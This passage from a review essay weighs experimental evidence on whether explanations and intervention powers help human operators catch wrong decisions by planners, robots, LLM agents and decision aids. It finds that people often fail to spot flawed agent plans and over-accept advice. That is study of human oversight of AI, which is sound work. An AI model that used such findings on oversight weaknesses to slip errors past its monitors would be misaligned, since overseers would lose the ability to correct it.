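The difference between 9 and 8.5 would have disappeared if one person had scored one more point. Even if everyone in one group had outscored everyone in the other, the evidence would have been weak. There are 20 ways to split six people into two groups of three, so a result like that would occur in 1 study out of 10 even if explanations made no difference. Eifler and Hoffmann say that the sample is too small for a statistical analysis. The study was more useful for finding a gap in the tool. Almost everyone started with a set of goals that no plan could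 meet, and the tool could only answer questions about an existing plan.

Eifler, Brandao and colleagues continued this line of work with crowd workers, who could also ask why no plan existed. An early version, *Plan-Property Dependencies are Useful*, had 40 participants for each of three tasks. *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies* (2022) raised this to 100 per task, half with explanations and half without. Participants had up to 30 minutes and were paid £5, plus a bonus of up to £2.50 for better plans.

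| Task | Conflicts | Better plans with explanations? | Average helpfulness rating (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive a family to its activities | 25 | Yes, throughout | 6 |
| Deliver packages with limited fuel | 37 | Yes, from minute 15 | 6 |
| Collect and send data with a Mars rover | 102 | No significant difference | 6 |

People rated the explanations as equally helpful in all three tasks, including the rover task, where they had no significant effect on the plans. This supports the warning by Buçinca and colleagues against measuring people's opinions instead of their performance.

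Inexperience may partly explain the weak result with the rover. People who had already done one of the other tasks did better on the rover task than newcomers. The advantage of explanations was also larger among these returning participants than in the whole sample, though still not significant. Operators use the same tool every day, so they might gain more from such explanations than first-time users.

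The gains in the other two tasks may be too high because Eifler and colleagues removed people who could have asked questions but never did, with no matching filter for the group without explanations. Suppose explanations are useless, and a quarter of the people in each group make little effort and reach 40% of the maximum score, while the rest reach 80%. The group without explanations would average 70%. If the filter removed all the low-effort people from the other group, it would average 80%, and the explanations would seem to add ten points. Eifler and colleagues also removed people from both groups who hadn't seriously attempted the task, which reduces this problem by an unknown amount. Comparing everyone in their originally assigned groups would avoid the problem.

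The score also differs from oversight because it records the best plan a person has found so far, so a change that makes the plan worse only wastes time. A SWIM operator who overrides a good decision is penalised immediately. Eifler and colleagues explain in the earlier version that the planner also ignored the points and looked for any plan that met the chosen goals. Participants therefore had good reason to keep changing the plan, and an experiment like this can't show whether explanations help people leave a good plan alone.

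Conflict explanations, like the alternative routes in the experiment by Sukkerd and colleagues, rely on the software's description of the world being correct. Eifler and colleagues asked the people without explanations what they would have liked to know, and 14% of the answers were about that description, for example whether somebody could leave a guitar at the music lesson. If the description wrongly requires the guitar to come home straight away, the software will report a conflict that doesn't exist.

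### Explanations in conversation

A March 2026 study by Fouilhé and colleagues tested whether people do better when they can discuss the conflicts with a language model. Of the 131 participants, 65 chose questions from a fixed list and got templated answers. The other 66 could type their own questions or pick from suggestions, and GPT-4.1-mini interpreted the questions and phrased the answers. The same algorithms computed the conflicts for both groups. Participants had 15 minutes to plan a family's day, and the best possible plan scored 27.

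That plan was not obvious, because it gave up six activities worth 10 points in total, including a drink with friends, which at 3 points was among the most valuable on the list. Someone who committed to all the 3-point activities first, a common kind of strategy in the earlier study, would have missed it.

| | Templates | Conversation |
|---|---|---|
| Average score (of 27) | 20.5 | 20.8 |
| Reached the best plan | 13.8% | 15.2% |
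| Average time | 14.0 minutes | 13.9 minutes |
| Questions asked | 22.8 | 11.4 |

Plan scores did not differ significantly between the chat and the templates, but people who used the chat rated the interface as significantly more helpful for improving their plans. Given the spread of the scores, the data are compatible with anything from a template advantage of about 1.2 points to a chat advantage of about 1.8 points. If the true difference is the 0.3 points observed, a study would need more than 3,000 people per group to detect it reliably. The chat may have made the work more pleasant, but there is little sign that it improved the plans.

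Fouilhé and colleagues put more weight on two other results. Chat users seemed to need fewer attempts to reach a good plan, though this trend was not significant and their scores over time were no better. Chat users who asked more questions also scored higher (correlation 0.33), while template users showed no such pattern. Asking questions may have helped, but people who try harder probably also ask more questions. Randomly assigning people different question limits would test whether asking more questions itself raises scores.

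Fouilhé and colleagues did not include a group without explanations because the 2022 study had already found that conflict explanations work. But the 2022 study found no significant benefit on its hardest task, which had 102 conflicts, and the new task had more than twice as many. The templates may therefore not have helped anyone here, in which case the chat was no better than an interface that didn't help.

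The chat can also introduce new errors. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions and found that the language model had interpreted 91 correctly, but they did not check whether its summaries of the conflicts were accurate. If a summary left out one of several conflicts, the user might drop a goal and then find that the plan still fails. In this study, the user would discover the omission the next time they ran the planner, but an operator who relied on such a summary to approve a change to a live system might only discover it afterwards.

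### Helping a robot that has stopped

When a robot fails, people have to work out what went wrong before they can help. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (2021), in *Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, showed people a simulated robot that had to carry an object from a dining table to a kitchen counter and got stuck. The failure had one of six causes, such as an object that was hidden or out of reach, or an error in the robot's controller. Participants chose the cause and the remedy.

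The robot's explanations varied in two ways. They could include the context, meaning the reason why an action failed, and the history, meaning the last action that had succeeded:

- **Action only:** the robot could not find the object.
- **Action and context:** the robot could not find the object because it is hidden from view.
- **Action and history:** the robot finished scanning the area but could not find the object.
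- **All three:** the robot finished scanning the area but could not find the object because it is hidden from view.

A fifth group got no explanations. Everyone first diagnosed six failures without help, then twelve more, this time with explanations for the other four groups. Das and colleagues measured how much each person's F1 score improved. The score is higher when people recognise a cause whenever it occurs and don't name it when it doesn't. Comparing improvements accounts for some people starting out better than others. The group without explanations shows how much people learn just from practice and feedback on their answers.

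Das and colleagues recruited 80 people and excluded 10 who made no mistakes in the first six cases, assuming they weren't novices. Explanations with context helped the remaining 70 most. People who got them improved more at naming the cause than people with no explanation (p = 0.001) or with explanations that lacked context (p = 0.014). They also improved more at choosing the remedy than people with no explanation (p = 0.007). The published test statistics imply gains over no explanation of roughly 1.2 standard deviations for the cause and 1.0 for the remedy. These are large effects, but each of the five groups had only 13 to 15 people, so the true sizes could be quite different.

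The benefit of including history was less clear. People whose explanations included it did better than people given no explanation, but adding it did not significantly improve the choice of remedy overall. *Explainable AI for System Failures* (2020), an earlier version of the work, compared only action-based and context-based explanations. It found that context led to better remedies than the action alone or no explanation.

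The explanations with all three parts helped most when the cause was internal, such as a software error that the pictures of the scene didn't show. For these failures, they improved both the diagnosis (p = 0.002) and the choice of remedy (p = 0.044) compared with no explanation. For failures that people could see, the diagnosis improved but no difference in remedies was significant. This fits Guo and colleagues' idea that an explanation is worth more when it gives people something they can't get from what they already see. An operator who can watch SWIM's response time rise needs less help with that than with a server that has silently failed to start.

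Part of the benefit is almost automatic. An explanation that the object is hidden from view already gives the cause, so asking someone to name it mostly tests reading. Choosing the remedy takes another step, although each cause had exactly one correct remedy. The scripted explanations were also always true. In practice, an automated diagnosis can be wrong, and a person who trusts it will then confidently apply the wrong remedy.

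Das and colleagues came close to testing this when they trained a neural network to write the explanations. In an office not used in training, the trained versions produced exactly the right sentence in about 82% of cases on average. The versions often confused an object that was too far away with one that was too close to others. Das and colleagues picked the best of ten versions and showed its explanations to some of 41 new participants. Participants who saw the explanations improved at naming the cause much more than those who did not (p < 0.001), but their advantage in choosing remedies was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.06).

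Das and colleagues conclude that the generated explanations were as effective as the scripted ones, because the two groups did not differ significantly. But with 12 to 15 people per group, a sizeable difference could easily have gone undetected. They also chose the best version of the network by its performance on the same office scenes they used in the study, which makes its explanations look more reliable than they would be elsewhere. They don't report how people did on the failures that the network explained wrongly, where an overseer would have to disagree with the explanation.

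### Editing and supervising an agent's plan

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) studied the effect of giving people more control over a plan without adding explanations. An agent built on GPT-3.5-turbo handled everyday tasks in a simulation, such as booking flights and paying a credit card bill. It first wrote a step-by-step plan, then carried out each step as an action. The study randomly assigned 248 people to four groups, which could edit the plan, supervise the execution, do both, or do neither. People who supervised the execution could approve each action, give feedback or replace the action with their own.

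Each person did six tasks. The agent's plan was flawed in three of them and correct in the other three, according to the researchers' ratings. These percentages of tasks that ended correctly show how much depended on the task:

| Task | Problem | No involvement | Edit plan | Supervise execution | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency twice | Plan combines two actions in one step | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
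| Book a TV repair | At least one step of the plan calls for the wrong action | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set and change alarms | None | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Agent tends to pick an unsuitable itinerary | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average of all six tasks | | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

Involving people made no significant difference on average, but it helped when they could correct the step that was going wrong. In the currency task, the agent could carry out only one action per step, so it always missed one of the two transactions unless somebody split the step. In the trip task, the plan was fine but the agent made mistakes while carrying it out, so only people who supervised the execution could correct them. Their supervision raised the success rate from about 5% to about 22%.

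In the alarm task, where the plan was already correct, people who could edit it had a significantly lower success rate. When people could only edit, they gained 10 percentage points on the broken currency plan and lost 20 on the good alarm plan. By a rough calculation from these two tasks, letting people edit would help overall only if more than two-thirds of the plans were broken. Other tasks would give other figures, but when a system is usually right, people have more chances to spoil a good decision than to fix a bad one.

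### When people let a plausible plan through

He et al. also asked participants whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct result. In the two groups that could not edit, everybody judged the same six plans, so their answers can be treated as hits and false alarms. Averaged over the tasks, these 127 people distrusted the flawed plans and the correct plans equally often, 13% of the time. That gives a d′ of zero and a criterion of about 1.1, so they could not tell the two kinds of plan apart and were very reluctant to object. The flawed plans were all for tasks that people in a pilot study had considered riskier, such as moving money, but this did not make participants noticeably more suspicious.

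These figures come from the published averages and depend on the researchers' strict ratings of the plans. The plan for paying the credit card bill was rated as flawed, but the agent completed that task correctly 78% of the time without human involvement, so most people who trusted the plan were right about the result. The currency plan is a clearer case, because it could not succeed as written and about 85% of these people trusted it anyway. He and colleagues suggest that the plans' tidy structure made them look right. One participant wrote that the plans looked nice and left no room for improvement.

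In the trip task, about 60% of participants who had no involvement also trusted a wrong outcome after seeing it. Giving people control did not significantly improve their judgement of whether to trust plans or results. It lowered their confidence and increased their workload, while their general trust in the agent stayed about the same.

The design of the tool may have hidden some of the benefit of oversight. Participants could not add a step once the agent had started carrying out a plan, so anyone who noticed the missing currency transaction at that point could not fix it. Sterz and colleagues would call this a lack of causal power. The agent's underlying model is also much weaker than current ones, so its error rates are a poor guide to newer agents. People's difficulty in spotting a neat but broken plan depends less on the model, although better agents may make rarer mistakes that are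 harder to see.

### Explanation and the power to act

These experiments changed different things, which makes it easy to credit explanations with the effects of control, or the other way round.

| Study | What differed between the groups | What participants could do | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eifler and colleagues | Explanations or none | Change the goals of a plan | Better plans in two of three tasks |
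| Fouilhé and colleagues | Chat or templates | Change the goals of a plan | No significant difference in plans |
| Das and colleagues | Content of the explanation, or none | Name a cause and a remedy | Better diagnoses and remedies with context |
| He and colleagues | Power to edit or supervise | Depended on the group | No consistent improvement |

In the 2022 planning study, both groups had the same power to change the plan, so the explanations are the most likely cause of the gains that remain after accounting for the filter on participants. Das and colleagues tested whether people could find the right remedy, but no robot carried it out. Participants in the study by He and colleagues saw what the agent intended to do at each step, but not why it had chosen that step or what alternatives it had rejected.

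The effects of explanation and control probably depend on each other. Someone who cannot tell good plans from bad ones (a d′ of zero) is as likely to do harm as good with a veto button. An explanation that helped them tell the plans apart would make the button more useful. In the experiment on robot routes, explanations did help participants tell plans apart, but participants could not change the route. To measure how much explanations add to control, an experiment would have to give some people only the explanation, some only the power to intervene, some both and some neither.

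## What happens when trained operators supervise automation that explains itself?

The people who edited plans or diagnosed stuck robots had only one problem to attend to. Human-factors researchers have tested people in conditions closer to an operator's, where a system makes recommendations while participants also handle messages and other work. Some have also recruited professionals, including ship navigators and nuclear control-room operators. But the most detailed count of how many wrong recommendations people caught and missed comes from participants who were 21 on average and had trained for 90 minutes.

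### What, why and what next

Automation transparency is the human-factors term for displays that show what an automated system is doing, why, and what it expects to happen. The dominant version is the Situation Awareness-Based Agent Transparency model, or SAT, which Jessie Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014. Situation awareness means noticing what is going on, understanding what it means, and anticipating what will happen next. SAT has a level of display for each of the three. For a SWIM controller that shuts down a server, the levels might look like this:

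- **Level 1, what:** "Shutting down one of ten servers to save money."
- **Level 2, why:** "Requests have dropped by a third, and nine servers can handle the rest."
- **Level 3, what next:** "Response time should stay under 0.3 seconds, with a 10% chance that it won't."

Experiments usually add the levels one at a time and compare the results. Each level gives an operator something different to check. At level 2, where XRL-DINE's sentence about step 13 belongs, an operator who knows that a sale starts in ten minutes can see that the controller has mistaken a lull for a lasting drop. Level 3 gives a prediction that the operator can compare with what happens.

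Outside human factors, "transparent" often describes a system so smooth that people don't notice it. Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe (2020), in *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency*, call this seeing through the automation, as opposed to seeing into it. Hiding automation can free operators for other work, provided that it fails safely. The MCAS software on the Boeing 737 MAX 8 did not fail safely. It could push the aircraft's nose down without any command from the pilots, and e-mails between its developers and the regulator show that the developers meant it to work unnoticed. Faulty sensor readings triggered it before two fatal crashes. *The B737 MAX 8 Accidents as Operational Experiences With Automation Transparency* treats the crashes as a catastrophic failure of transparency and notes that research rarely draws on the experience of real crews. The crashes are a good argument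 against hiding automation, but they don't show whether a better display would have let the crews recover in time.

Besides performance, transparency experiments often measure situation awareness and workload, the mental effort a task takes. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2024) reviews these outcomes in safety-critical work. Researchers often measure workload with the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire in which participants rate things like mental demand, time pressure and frustration. They can measure situation awareness by questioning participants during the task. An explanation that improves one decision may still not be worth reading if it leaves the operator no time for the next.

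### An adviser that was wrong a third of the time

In *Agent Reasoning Transparency*, Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) recruited 60 people through a university and had each supervise a convoy of three vehicles driving through a simulated city. When an icon on the map showed a possible hazard ahead, a software agent called RoboLeader suggested a detour, and the participant accepted or rejected it. Some messages from a commander reported that a hazard had cleared, which meant the original route was safe again and RoboLeader's suggestion was wrong.

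At the same time, participants also had to watch camera feeds for threats around the convoy, answer the commander's questions, and ignore messages for other units. A new message arrived about every 30 seconds. Over three half-hour missions, RoboLeader made 18 suggestions, 6 of them wrong.

Wright and colleagues randomly assigned 20 people to each of three versions of RoboLeader. The first only recommended a detour. The second added the reason, such as a possible roadside bomb. The third also gave the time since RoboLeader had received the report. In every version, participants had all the information they needed to choose correctly without RoboLeader.

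| | No reason | Reason | Reason and time of report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 6) | 3.25 | 1.14 | 2.65 |
| Right suggestions rejected (of 12) | 0.85 | 1.10 | 0.75 |
| Hit rate | 46% | 81% | 56% |
| False alarm rate | 7% | 9% | 6% |
| d′ | 1.4 | 2.2 | 1.7 |
| Criterion c | 0.79 | 0.23 | 0.69 |
| Time to decide (seconds) | 7.6 | 7.5 | 8.1 |
| Trust rating (12 to 84) | 58.6 | 54.4 | 61.6 |

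The hit rates, false alarm rates, d′ and criterion are approximate because they are calculated from the group averages that Wright and colleagues published. Giving the reason for a suggestion cut the number of wrong suggestions people accepted by almost two-thirds (p = 0.001). People got better at telling wrong suggestions from right ones and became readier to object, but they did not take longer to decide.

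The reason may have helped by showing participants what to check. Someone who reads that RoboLeader recommends a detour because of a possible bomb can remember that the commander has just declared the area clear, whereas a bare recommendation doesn't show which message matters. A reason could also expose RoboLeader's mistakes because participants had newer information than the agent. The SWIM controller that adds servers to cope with bots makes the same kind of mistake. If RoboLeader had misread the map and confidently reported a bomb that was never there, the reason might have helped much less, but Wright and colleagues didn't test that.

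Individual participants differed widely from the averages. Eight of the 60 accepted all six wrong suggestions, and six of those eight had received no reasons. Seventeen accepted none, and 15 of those had received reasons. An organisation with one operator on shift would want to know how that person responds to wrong suggestions.

Measuring accuracy across all 18 suggestions would have made the benefit of giving reasons look smaller, because two-thirds of the suggestions were right and most people accepted those with or without them. The group given reasons scored 15.7 out of 18 and the group without them 14.1, a difference that just missed significance (p = 0.053).

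### Trust was lowest where people caught the most

Participants who saw the reason alone rejected the most wrong suggestions but gave RoboLeader the lowest trust ratings. They also rated its usability lowest, significantly below both other groups. The group that also saw the time of the report gave the highest trust ratings. A designer who went by these ratings would choose that version, although its users accepted more than twice as many wrong suggestions as those who saw the reason alone. Wright and colleagues had predicted that giving the reason would increase trust. They concluded that participants who saw the reason alone had been more critical of the agent.

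Situation awareness didn't match oversight performance either. Wright and colleagues asked separate questions about what participants noticed, whether they understood it, and what they expected next. People who saw the reason and the time of the report noticed significantly more than those who saw only the reason. Wright and colleagues suggest they may have given more attention to their surroundings and less to the route. The group that caught the most errors also scored highest on understanding, but the differences between groups on that measure were small enough to be chance.

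None of the versions significantly changed the overall workload rating. Measurements of pupil size and eye movements, available for 36 of the participants, showed no difference either. But participants filled in the workload questionnaire only once, after all three missions, and an average over an hour and a half can hide a short overload. *Understanding automation transparency and its adaptive design implications in safety–critical systems* describes how operators' workload jumps and their decisions suffer when something unexpected happens and they can't understand what the automation is doing.

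### Why did the extra information do harm?

Adding the time of the report removed more than two-thirds of the gain from giving the reason. Wright and colleagues had predicted some loss because they thought too much information would overload people, so the result is less likely to be a fluke than an unpredicted one. But each group had 20 people and scores varied widely, so the size of the loss is uncertain.

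Wright and colleagues blame ambiguity. They meant the time of each report to prompt people to judge the quality of the information, but it didn't tell them how reliable the report was. A four-hour-old report of a bomb might be out of date, or the bomb might still be there. Unsure which, people may have deferred to RoboLeader. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) did a related analysis of eye movements in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior*. They conclude that people with the most information were probably overwhelmed, while those with none were complacent.

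The workload ratings from the convoy experiment seem to fit people who had relaxed better than people who were overloaded. People who saw the time of the report rated time pressure and frustration lower than those who saw only the reason, though neither difference met the strict threshold the researchers set for testing six ratings. Operators who have stopped checking and operators who can't keep up will both accept bad decisions, but the first need a prompt to check and the second need less to read.

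A second experiment, with 60 new participants, suggests that the benefit of giving reasons depends on the situation. This time the map showed hazards on the suggested detour as well as on the original route, and RoboLeader's explanations listed each hazard and how much weight RoboLeader had given it. These explanations had little effect on how many wrong suggestions people accepted. Individual differences, such as spatial ability, mattered more than in the first experiment.

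One reading is that people could now see for themselves most of what RoboLeader had to explain. Guo and colleagues' point about rational decision-makers would then apply, since an explanation adds nothing to facts that a person already has and can use. Wright and colleagues conclude that more information about the surroundings may offset some of the harm done by a confusing explanation. For a SWIM operator, a label showing which requests come from known bots could therefore be more useful than a longer account of the controller's reasoning.

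### Several vehicles at once, and what the reviews found

More information helped participants in an experiment by Mercado and colleagues (2016), *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*. They played an operator directing several unmanned vehicles through a computer. For each mission, an agent recommended a best plan and a second choice. Each participant completed eight missions at each of three levels of transparency. In three of every eight missions, the agent was wrong because of outside information, such as the commander's intent.

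Performance, trust and perceived usability increased with transparency, but workload and response time did not. Unlike RoboLeader's suggestions, the agent's plans came with an alternative, so people could compare two options instead of judging one by itself. Alternatives probably also helped the Mechanical Turk workers judge robot routes.

The highest level in this study included information about uncertainty, which may be easier to use than the age of a report. An operator who reads that the agent is unsure knows to look harder, but one who reads that a report is four hours old has to work out what that implies. The two displays were tested in separate experiments with different tasks, so this is only a guess about why one helped and the other did harm.

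Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency and Evidence for Its Impact*, reviewed five early studies, including those by Mercado and Wright and their colleagues. Three years later, Skraaning and colleagues assessed the evidence for the SAT model. Their conclusions are broadly similar:

| Outcome | Bhaskara | Skraaning and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Better with reasons, sometimes worse with more information | Sometimes as the model predicts, sometimes not |
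| Workload | No clear effect | Weak, or limited to some kinds of workload |
| Situation awareness | Only one study measured it; better until uncertainty information was added | Small gains in one study, none in another |
| Trust | Inconsistent | Sometimes convincing, sometimes confined to part of the data |

The agreement is less impressive than it looks because both reviews draw largely on the same few studies, mostly of decision aids for military tasks. Bhaskara also found no clear effect on response time, which is encouraging for operators with a minute to veto a server. But participants given longer explanations may have skimmed them, and average response times can't distinguish skimming from quick understanding.

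Skraaning and colleagues think it is too early to accept SAT as a validated design framework. Researchers have built quite different displays from the model, even within the laboratory that developed it, and have put the same information at different levels in different interfaces. A finding that "level 2 helps" may therefore apply only to the wording and display tested. In the convoy experiment, for example, adding a few characters about the time of a report removed most of the benefit.

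Letting operators decide how much to see, as XRL-DINE does with the number of decisions it flags, may not solve the problem. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues found that greater transparency made people's use of automation more accurate, but that letting them choose the level was no better than a fixed setting. An operator with a year's experience of a dashboard may still choose better than a new user.

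### Ship navigators and nuclear operators

In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) asked 34 nautical navigators to interpret information from an autonomous system that keeps ships from colliding or running aground. Van de Merwe's dissertation, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, reports that transparency affected situation awareness and task performance in this setting but not mental workload. It concludes that supervisors need insight into an autonomous system's reasoning to supervise it safely and effectively.

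The navigators knew things that few students know, such as how other ships usually behave, but their task was to interpret what the system displayed. That task is closer to the comprehension test for XRL-DINE, which had mostly academic participants, than to the convoy experiment. Measuring how often navigators object when the system is wrong and the bridge is busy would require a separate test.

*Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three experiments with nuclear control-room operators. Transparency brought the expected benefits for component-level automation, which controls individual pieces of equipment. The third experiment did not replicate these benefits for automation that took over carrying out procedures. Skraaning and Jamieson advise caution in extending the transparency principle to automation that behaves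 like an agent.

Most self-adaptive controllers resemble the automation in that third experiment. The SWIM controller chooses a change and carries it out without an operator working through the steps alongside it. A display showing that a valve is under automatic control gives an operator one fact to keep in mind. When a program works through a procedure, the operator has to follow a series of actions and the conditions behind each, then compare them with what should have happened. This extra work might explain why the results differed, but so might many other things, including the design of the particular display. Either way, we can't assume that good results for transparency on simple automation will carry over to a controller like SWIM's, even with trained staff.

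### Can students and crowd workers stand in for operators?

How much students' lack of operator knowledge affects an experiment depends on the task. In the convoy experiment, the commander's messages gave everyone the facts that made a suggestion wrong, so a careful student could do as well as a soldier. A website operator, by contrast, has to remember that the marketing department sent out a newsletter that morning and realise that it matters. Explanations are more useful to people who can check them against what they know, so a study whose participants lack domain knowledge could underestimate the benefit. It could also overestimate it, because experienced operators may notice the problem before they read the explanation.

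Wright and colleagues cite earlier research in which inexperience, high workload and consistently reliable automation all encourage people to trust a system too much. Inexperience would make students more trusting than operators, but reliable automation would make operators more trusting than students, because the systems operators supervise rarely fail. In the convoy experiment, people who did well on a test of mentally rotating cubes chose routes much better than others did, but only in one of the three groups, the one that saw the reason alone. If employers select for that ability, or the job develops it, results from students will understate what operators could gain.

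The biggest difference between laboratory experiments and real work is how often the automation fails. RoboLeader made a wrong suggestion about every 15 minutes, and the agent for the unmanned vehicles was wrong in three missions out of eight, which is too often for either to be put into service. If a SWIM controller made one serious mistake a week, its operator would need six weeks to see as many errors as the students saw in an afternoon. The rates from the convoy experiment would be quite good if they held. If 10 out of 100 decisions were wrong, an operator who was given reasons would catch about 8 of them and needlessly veto about 8 of the 90 correct ones. But those rates come from people who had learned during the session that RoboLeader was unreliable.

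Two-hour sessions also leave out most of what makes a long watch difficult. Wright and colleagues excluded three people who fell asleep during the first convoy experiment and two who fell asleep during the second. That is sensible when testing a display on people who are awake, but operators also fall asleep on quiet night shifts, and an explanation can't help them if they aren't looking at it.

Stakes were low in the convoy experiment. Participants received $15 an hour or course credit, and the instructions told them that any detour was at least as safe as the original route, so accepting a wrong suggestion did the convoy little harm. Participants may have accepted suggestions they would have challenged if the detour had been dangerous. But real stakes don't necessarily make people more willing to object. Operators who have to justify every veto to a manager might hesitate more than students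 who never see the experimenter again.

Time pressure was also lower than it seemed. Participants had 15 seconds to acknowledge a suggestion, but once they did, the simulation paused until they decided. If nobody responded, the convoy stayed on its original route. In SWIM, by contrast, the controller's change goes ahead unless the operator stops it. The experiment therefore tested a person in the loop, and its figures probably understate how often operators on the loop would accept errors, since they can let one through while busy with something else.

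There is still a good case for using students and crowd workers, because most experiments compare displays, and the difference between groups then matters more than the absolute scores. If students miss more errors than operators would under both displays, the comparison can still be correct. To make sure participants knew the task, Wright and colleagues also required them to score at least 90% on a test before starting, and excluded two people who couldn't.

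Studies of crowd workers also have the advantage of larger samples. A study that divides 34 professionals into two groups can reliably detect only differences of about one standard deviation or more, a very large effect. With 200 crowd workers, the detectable difference falls to about 0.4 standard deviations. Testing every professional under every condition, as Mercado and colleagues did with their participants, reduces this disadvantage but doesn't eliminate it, and people may carry over what they learned from one display to the next. A small study of professionals that finds no effect is therefore weak evidence that a display doesn't work.

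Expertise may also make less difference than people expect. If recommendations shift operators' criterion as much as novices', as Benk and Miller's word-puzzle results suggest, studies with crowd workers could show whether an explanation makes people more willing to accept a system's recommendations, though not how many errors an experienced operator would catch.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, are more sceptical and question whether existing data on human performance are suitable for design decisions in complex work. They are criticising a broader family of models about how much work to hand over to machines, but their own results on transparency give the doubt some support. Changing the automation removed the benefits in their third experiment, so replacing students with professionals solves only part of the problem. Testing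 30 licensed operators on a simple recommendation screen may reveal less about supervising a controller like SWIM's than testing 100 students on a faithful simulation of it, provided that the students have to notice the bad decisions for themselves and stop them in time.

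## Do explanations make people accept wrong automated decisions?

In the convoy experiment, people who read the reason for a detour accepted far fewer wrong suggestions. But researchers who study AI-assisted decision making, where a system gives advice and a person makes the final choice, have often found that explanations made people more likely to accept advice, whether it was right or wrong. Later experiments suggest why the results differ. An explanation seems to help people reject wrong advice when it makes the mistake easy to spot. Otherwise it seems to have little effect or to make the advice more convincing.

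### Early results: more acceptance of right and wrong advice

Many early studies reported that explanations made people more accurate. In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed that these studies had almost always used a system that was much more accurate than its users. Anything that persuades people to follow such a system's advice will raise their accuracy, even if they stop thinking. Bansal and colleagues therefore chose test cases on which the system did about as well as people working alone. It was right on 84% of the beer and book reviews that participants classified as positive or negative, and on 65% of selected logic questions from the US law school admission test.

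About 100 people took part in each condition. The comparison group saw the system's recommendation and its confidence. Other groups also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or sentences in a review or a written argument of one or two sentences for a logic question. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time, compared with 89% for people who saw the recommendation and confidence and 88% for those who also saw the system's explanation of its recommendation. Explanations did not significantly improve accuracy on any of the three tasks.

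The average combines two opposite effects. On the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the recommended answer made people more accurate when the system was right and less accurate when it was wrong. This looks like a change in the criterion, since people became more reluctant to object to advice whether it was right or wrong.

The logic questions used by Bansal and colleagues show how explanations can make people accept wrong recommendations. They took explanations of the correct answers from a test preparation book. The book didn't explain the wrong answers, so they wrote an argument for each one in the same tone. Participants who received a wrong recommendation therefore read a fluent argument for it.

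For the book reviews, however, explanations raised accuracy by 5% when the system was wrong. Most people working alone judged those reviews correctly, and participants learned after each answer whether they were right. Bansal and colleagues suspect that people saw the system make obvious mistakes and stopped following its advice. Operators who can spot an error unaided may resist a persuasive explanation, but they also need explanations least.

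Some participants also saw an argument for the second most likely answer, either every time or only when the system was unsure. The second approach made people less likely to agree with uncertain recommendations, but it didn't improve their final answers. Someone who doubts the advice still has to work out the right answer. In the robot experiment, by contrast, each alternative route came with numbers that people could multiply by their prices.

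Participants were more likely to find the AI's assistance useful when they saw expert-written explanations that adapted to the system's confidence than when they saw only the confidence, although their accuracy was no better. On the beer task, 70% found the assistance useful with these explanations, compared with 57% without them. The gap was similar on the other two tasks (65% against 49%, and 63% against 45%).

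Professional training does not remove the problem. Jabbour and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, gave 457 hospital clinicians descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and asked how likely three diagnoses were. The clinicians were shown predictions, some from a standard model and others from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. Half of the clinicians also saw image-based explanations of the predictions.

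| | Prediction only | Prediction and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points | −9.1 points |

The figures are changes in diagnostic accuracy from a baseline of 73%. Explanations reduced the accuracy lost to the biased model by about two percentage points, but this difference was not significant (the confidence interval ran from 2.7 points worse to 7.2 points better). So explanations did not clearly make clinicians more gullible or clearly protect them. An image showing which parts of an X-ray a model used isn't enough for a doctor to judge whether the diagnosis follows from them.

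### Making people think before they see the advice

If people accept advice because they haven't thought about the problem, an interface could make them think first. Designers call such features cognitive forcing. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three:

- People decided for themselves, then saw the advice and could change their answer.
- People waited 30 seconds for the advice to appear.
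- People saw the advice only if they clicked a button to ask for it.

Buçinca and colleagues asked people to look at a photo of a meal and replace the ingredient richest in carbohydrates with something similar in flavour. A simulated AI suggested replacements, with estimates of the carbohydrates saved and the similarity in flavour. It misidentified the ingredient to replace in a quarter of the meals. The researchers analysed the answers of 199 people, who each tried two of the interfaces or, in some cases, worked without AI.

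| Choosing the ingredient to replace | No AI | Ordinary explanations | Cognitive forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right answer when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |

Forcing reduced overreliance by 16 percentage points, but people who had no advice still did far better on the meals that the system got wrong. The three forms of forcing didn't differ significantly from one another.

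People caught more of the AI's errors with forcing, but their accuracy over all meals was practically the same as without it, so they must have lost accuracy elsewhere. The averages imply that when the AI was right, people chose the right ingredient about 72% of the time with ordinary explanations and about 67% with forcing. By a rough conversion, d′ rose from 0.2 to 0.5 and the criterion fell from 0.5 to 0.2. People apparently became a little better at telling good advice from bad and also more willing to reject any advice. A site owner who loses far more from a missed error than from a needless veto would welcome both changes.

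Users found the system more complex with forcing (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). Trust (3.89 to 3.56) and the wish to use the system (3.75 to 3.44) fell mainly among people who enjoy demanding mental work, a trait psychologists call need for cognition. These people also gained most consistently from forcing. Across the whole sample, people did best on the AI's mistakes in the conditions they trusted and liked least, much like the students in the convoy experiment.

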